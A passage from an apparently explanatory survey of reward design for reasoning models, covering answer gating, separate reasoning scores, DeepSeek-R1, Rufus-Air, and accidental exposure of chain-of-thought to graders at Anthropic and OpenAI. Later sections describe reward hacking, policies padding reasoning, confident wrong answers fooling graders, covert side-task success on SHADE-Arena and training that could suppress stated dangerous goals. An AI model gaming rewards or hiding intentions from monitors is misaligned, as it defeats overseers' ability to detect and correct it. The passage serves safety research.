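where F1 is the word overlap with the reference answer, σ is the sigmoid, and b is the total for search behavior. Suppose b is 0.4. A completely wrong answer earned 0.4 under the old reward and now earns 0, while a perfect answer earns 1.29. A half-right answer earns 0.62, so the agent still gets some credit for good behavior as its answers improve.

In Verma's ablations, a version without the gate kept training but performed worse. The size of the benefit is unclear because early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, and the best agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1% in two later evaluations that each used 500 questions per dataset. The gap between those two averages is unexplained and is larger than the drop that led Verma to add the gate.

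DEPTH's template keeps formatting from earning extra reward, so only responses without a readable label need a rule. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) excludes malformed responses from both the group averages and the update. This avoids choosing a penalty but gives the policy no incentive to stop producing malformed responses.

### Scoring the reasoning separately

If people will read the reasoning, a developer may want to reward it without letting it affect the answer's score. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for open-ended instructions with the Thinking Checklist Reward (TCR).

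Of these runs, their baseline is the most similar to DEPTH. The policy writes its reasoning and its answer in separate marked fields, and a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores only the final answer. The researchers train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and use no drift penalty.

TCR adds a score for the reasoning. Before training, GPT-4o compares the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt and lists the considerations that made the preferred one better. During training, a second language model rates how well the policy's reasoning covers each item, from 2 to 10. If the average rating s is 6 or less, the reasoning score is 0. Otherwise, it is (s − 6)/4.

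Good reasoning often comes with good answers, so adding the reasoning score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. TCR keeps a running average, α, of the ratio between the reasoning score and the answer score. It subtracts α times the answer score from the reasoning score and ignores negative results. Suppose the reasoning averages 9, which earns 0.75, the answer scores 0.5 and α is 0.6. The difference is 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.45, which TCR multiplies by 0.05 to give a bonus of about 0.02.

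Such a small bonus matters mainly when the answers score about the same. If all eight responses to a prompt had equal answer scores and correct formats, the reasoning bonus alone would determine their advantages.

GPT-4.1 compared the resulting policies on 480 prompts from three test sets. The table shows the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, averaged over the sets.

| Model | Answer-only reward vs. original model | TCR vs. answer-only reward | TCR vs. version without subtraction |
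|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +7.0 | +8.6 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +12.4 | +10.9 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +6.8 | +9.3 | +8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +11.8 | +7.7 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | +5.8 | +7.8 | +5.3 |

A learned reward based only on the answer improved all five models, and rewarding the reasoning improved them further. With 480 prompts, the margin of error for each figure is about nine points, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single result. On AlpacaEval 2, TCR also had the highest length-adjusted win rate for every model, though for Llama 3.1 8B its lead was only 0.02 points.

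The experiment doesn't test the restriction, because no version gave the reward model the reasoning and the answer together. It also doesn't show why TCR helps. The checklist contains information about what people preferred, and a policy might benefit just as much if the judge applied it to the final answer, which the main ablations don't test. Those ablations do show that a checklist written for each prompt works better than one checklist for all prompts or a general rating of the reasoning.

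Responses became longer with TCR, but the final answers stayed about the same length, so most of the growth was in the reasoning. Longer reasoning can mention more checklist items, and the researchers don't separate this coverage from quality.

Because the explanations were shrinking, Liu and colleagues at Meta added rewards for length and for the quality of the reasoning. A language model judged quality using a rubric, for example by checking whether the reasoning correctly compared two profile pictures. The table gives F1 for detecting policy violations on one task.

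| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| With length added | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With length and rubric added | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Better reasoning seems to have improved the labels, which suggests that the answer-only policy had converged on short explanations too early. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the gains are uncertain. The four rewards also have equal weights, so a response with the wrong label could receive up to three-quarters of the maximum reward. Verma's gate would prevent this.

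Rewarding length alone is riskier. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which studied how to make reasoning easier to monitor, tested a reward for the number of reasoning tokens. After 50 training steps, 179 of 800 responses didn't finish, and another 37 used more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning. On programming problems, the policy padded its reasoning by copying the program it was about to submit. Meta's version rewards lengths within a target range, which limits such growth but doesn't ensure that the added words are useful.

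Scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately also requires separate inputs. *Learning to Be Monitored* uses the same language model for both judgments but calls it twice, once with the final answer removed and once with the reasoning removed. This combines DEPTH's split with the reversed split that Han and colleagues used.

Even then, ordinary GRPO adds the scores together and credits the total to every token. TCR does this, so a good checklist score also reinforces the words of the final answer. Some methods assign credit more narrowly. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a question needs reasoning, and gives the token that expresses this decision a separate training signal from the rest of the response.

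*RLP* (2025) measures the value of a thought directly. During pretraining, the model writes a thought before predicting the next token of a text. The thought's reward is the log-probability of the correct token with the thought, minus its log-probability under a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. Only the thought tokens receive credit.

A developer could adapt this measure to relation extraction. If a rationale raised the probability of the gold label from 50% to 80%, it would receive a reward of log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. But a rationale that stated the correct label and gave no reasons could raise the probability to almost 100% and receive about 0.69. The developer would have to remove statements of the label from the rationale before scoring it, and a policy might then learn to write rationales that imply the label in other words.

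## What AI developers report about the text their rewards read

### Different text for different rewards in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek also splits responses into fields, but it scores different fields for different aims. Its reasoning model R1 writes a block of reasoning, then a final summary for the user. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward model for helpfulness scores only the summary, while the reward model for harmlessness scores the reasoning as well.

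DeepSeek scores helpfulness on the summary alone, to focus on how useful and relevant the response is to the user and to limit interference with the reasoning. It scores harmlessness on the reasoning as well, because harmful content can appear anywhere in the generated text. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. While reasoning, the model calculates the quantities that would produce the most toxic gas, but its summary contains only a short warning. The quantities don't affect how helpful the warning is, but someone could misuse them, and anyone who runs R1 can read its reasoning because DeepSeek released the model's weights. A harmlessness template therefore has to include the reasoning, even when a helpfulness template leaves it out.

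DeepSeek built 66,000 preference pairs to train its helpfulness reward model. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs in which the two responses' average scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset, since a policy can pad a summary as easily as a rationale. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe.

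Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the corresponding reward model scores the response. The policy is therefore not penalized for harmful reasoning on a helpfulness prompt, and an unhelpful refusal on a safety prompt can score as well as a useful, safe answer.

DeepSeek also directly rewards the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are in English, this reward is 0.9. The company added it because the reasoning often mixed languages. In an ablation, the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result more readable. Language consistency would count as irrelevant if the only aim were a correct answer.

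For mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, since longer use could also lead to reward hacking. Scoring only the summary for helpfulness evidently didn't remove the concern about reward hacking. DeepSeek doesn't report a run in which the helpfulness reward model also scored the reasoning, so the paper doesn't show what effect excluding it had.

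### Length within the final response

Amazon's researchers also worried about long final responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The researchers put RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to do so.

The developers added the RLHF stage to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. Responses had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful during supervised fine-tuning and the stages that rewarded outcomes, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content.

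*Rufus-Air* is only weak evidence that Amazon restricts the reward model's input. Its description of the RLHF stage doesn't specify whether the software removes the model's thinking before the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores a response. Developers can aim to improve final responses without scoring them alone.

Training used a linear length penalty, which lowers the score of an overlong response only if its raw score is positive. If the penalty works by shrinking the score, this exception makes sense, because halving a score of −4 would raise it to −2. But it also leaves overlong responses with negative scores unpenalized. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, where the reward model gave even the preferred responses an average score of −4.23. The policy's own responses may score higher, but zero is an arbitrary threshold for the penalty.

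Chang and colleagues also measured the responses in three preference datasets before choosing their prompts.

| Dataset | Preferred responses, average tokens | Rejected responses, average tokens | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 4.18 |

Preferred responses were longer on average in every dataset, so length could be a cue even in a final response. But length doesn't fully explain the scores, since the largest score gap was in HelpSteer3, where the lengths differed by only 66 tokens. Rufus-Air's responses grew longer before the RLHF stage, so that growth isn't evidence against this reward model.

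The researchers plotted average response length during the RLHF run but didn't discuss how it changed or compare it with a run without the penalty. The penalty shows that they didn't trust the reward model alone to keep responses short. On Arena-Hard v2, a test scored by an AI judge, the RLHF stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Those gains come from the whole stage, so they don't show what the length penalty or the choice of scored text contributed.

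A confident tone in the answer itself can also earn reward. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test of the system it uses to detect reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The system detected about 90% of the reward hacks in the test, but it didn't reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer confidently enough for a grader to accept it. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader wouldn't prevent this, because the confident statement is part of the answer.

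### Keeping rewards away from reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic try to leave reasoning unscored so that the reward doesn't affect it, because they use the reasoning to look for signs of misbehavior. DEPTH hides rationales for a different reason, to keep irrelevant text from affecting the reward.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model that it can write anything in its reasoning without penalty, and compares this to people's freedom to think privately. Training still favors reasoning that leads to a high reward, but no grader is supposed to judge how the reasoning looks.

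Anthropic has a policy of not training against monitors that use a model's reasoning or internal activations. It is concerned that such training could teach a model to do well on a safety evaluation without behaving better elsewhere. Supervising the reasoning could have this effect even if the training tasks were quite different from the evaluation.

The policy had two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Filters with access to reasoning screened some of the fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models' transcripts, and a technical error exposed reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. Anthropic acknowledges that the chain of models behind these transcripts includes some that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that stops scoring reasoning may therefore still train models to imitate reasoning shaped by earlier scores.

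Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning, even without direct pressure on it, gives a complete account of how the model reached an answer. It claims only that Mythos Preview doesn't appear to reliably hide or misrepresent the step-by-step reasoning in its text. In one test, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce the model's performance on math problems, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

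### Reasoning exposed by mistake

A restriction on the reward's input works only if the software applies it correctly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

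In August, Anthropic published new estimates in its *Risk Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the following figures from it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Model | Share of episodes trained on with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic used for training. But the company also reported that it had believed almost all such leaks were gone and then found more. A news report on Webull describes the 2.7% figure as a lower bound and says new controls are meant to reduce the share below 0.1%.

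The AI safety organization Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), argues that simple checks could have found the larger error, such as inspecting the exact text that the reward function received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes contain exposed reasoning, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 4,000. If 0.2% do, the same inspection would find nothing 82% of the time. An earlier error in Opus 4.6's training, concentrated near the end, affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a check of this size would usually miss it.

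Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in many episodes and recalculating the reward. This tests the whole scoring system for spurious reward, and software can run it automatically. A developer using a template could do the same with rationales, and any change in the score beyond the grader's normal variation would reveal a leak. Inspecting the input is still useful because a leak may affect the score only for reasoning that the test doesn't include.

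Exposed reasoning affects the reward only if the reward code uses it. Anthropic confirms that preference models sometimes received the reasoning and could respond to its tone or content. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, so the shares in the table don't measure how much pressure training put on the reasoning.

### Estimating the effect

In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it may have affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. One source of concern was the model's result on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models.

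According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded in August that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena comparison is weak evidence for this conclusion because Mythos Preview differs from earlier models in many ways, and greater general ability could also make it better at keeping a task secret.

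OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) assesses OpenAI's account of language-model graders that received reasoning while grading responses. OpenAI found the problem using a new system that automatically detects such training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses in the relevant training.

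OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and a measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected. The rerun is better evidence than a comparison between different models, but OpenAI didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rerun also doesn't establish whether hiding reasoning from a grader makes its scores more accurate.

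Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes a harmful effect that these tests could miss. Suppose the policy mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Only 15 in a million responses would then receive a different score. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error.) The policy could still learn to stop mentioning the goal, without any noticeable change in the rest of its reasoning. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% probability that the training had suppressed such statements.

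The grader comparison was also too imprecise to rule out small effects. OpenAI measured how often graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't, but the two groups also had slightly different prompts. If the prompt change alone makes graders disagree 3% of the time, disagreement that the reasoning causes in a further 1% of cases could go unnoticed.

Even small effects of the reasoning on the reward matter because training runs are large. Redwood assumes that the training pressure on the reasoning is proportional to its influence on the reward. If the variation in reward caused by the reasoning had a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the total reward, training on 100 million responses would change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 responses whose reward depended on the reasoning alone. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against its assumption,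 but leading developers probably have better data.

OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much training on graded reasoning it takes to change the reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood finds this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions of bad intent might change at a different rate.

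Redwood recommends measuring the grader's sensitivity more precisely by scoring the same responses with and without their reasoning, averaging over several grading prompts, and dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward during training. If access to the reasoning changes the score by 0.02 points on average and rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 0.01. Developers could publish this ratio without revealing how much reinforcement learning they do, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.
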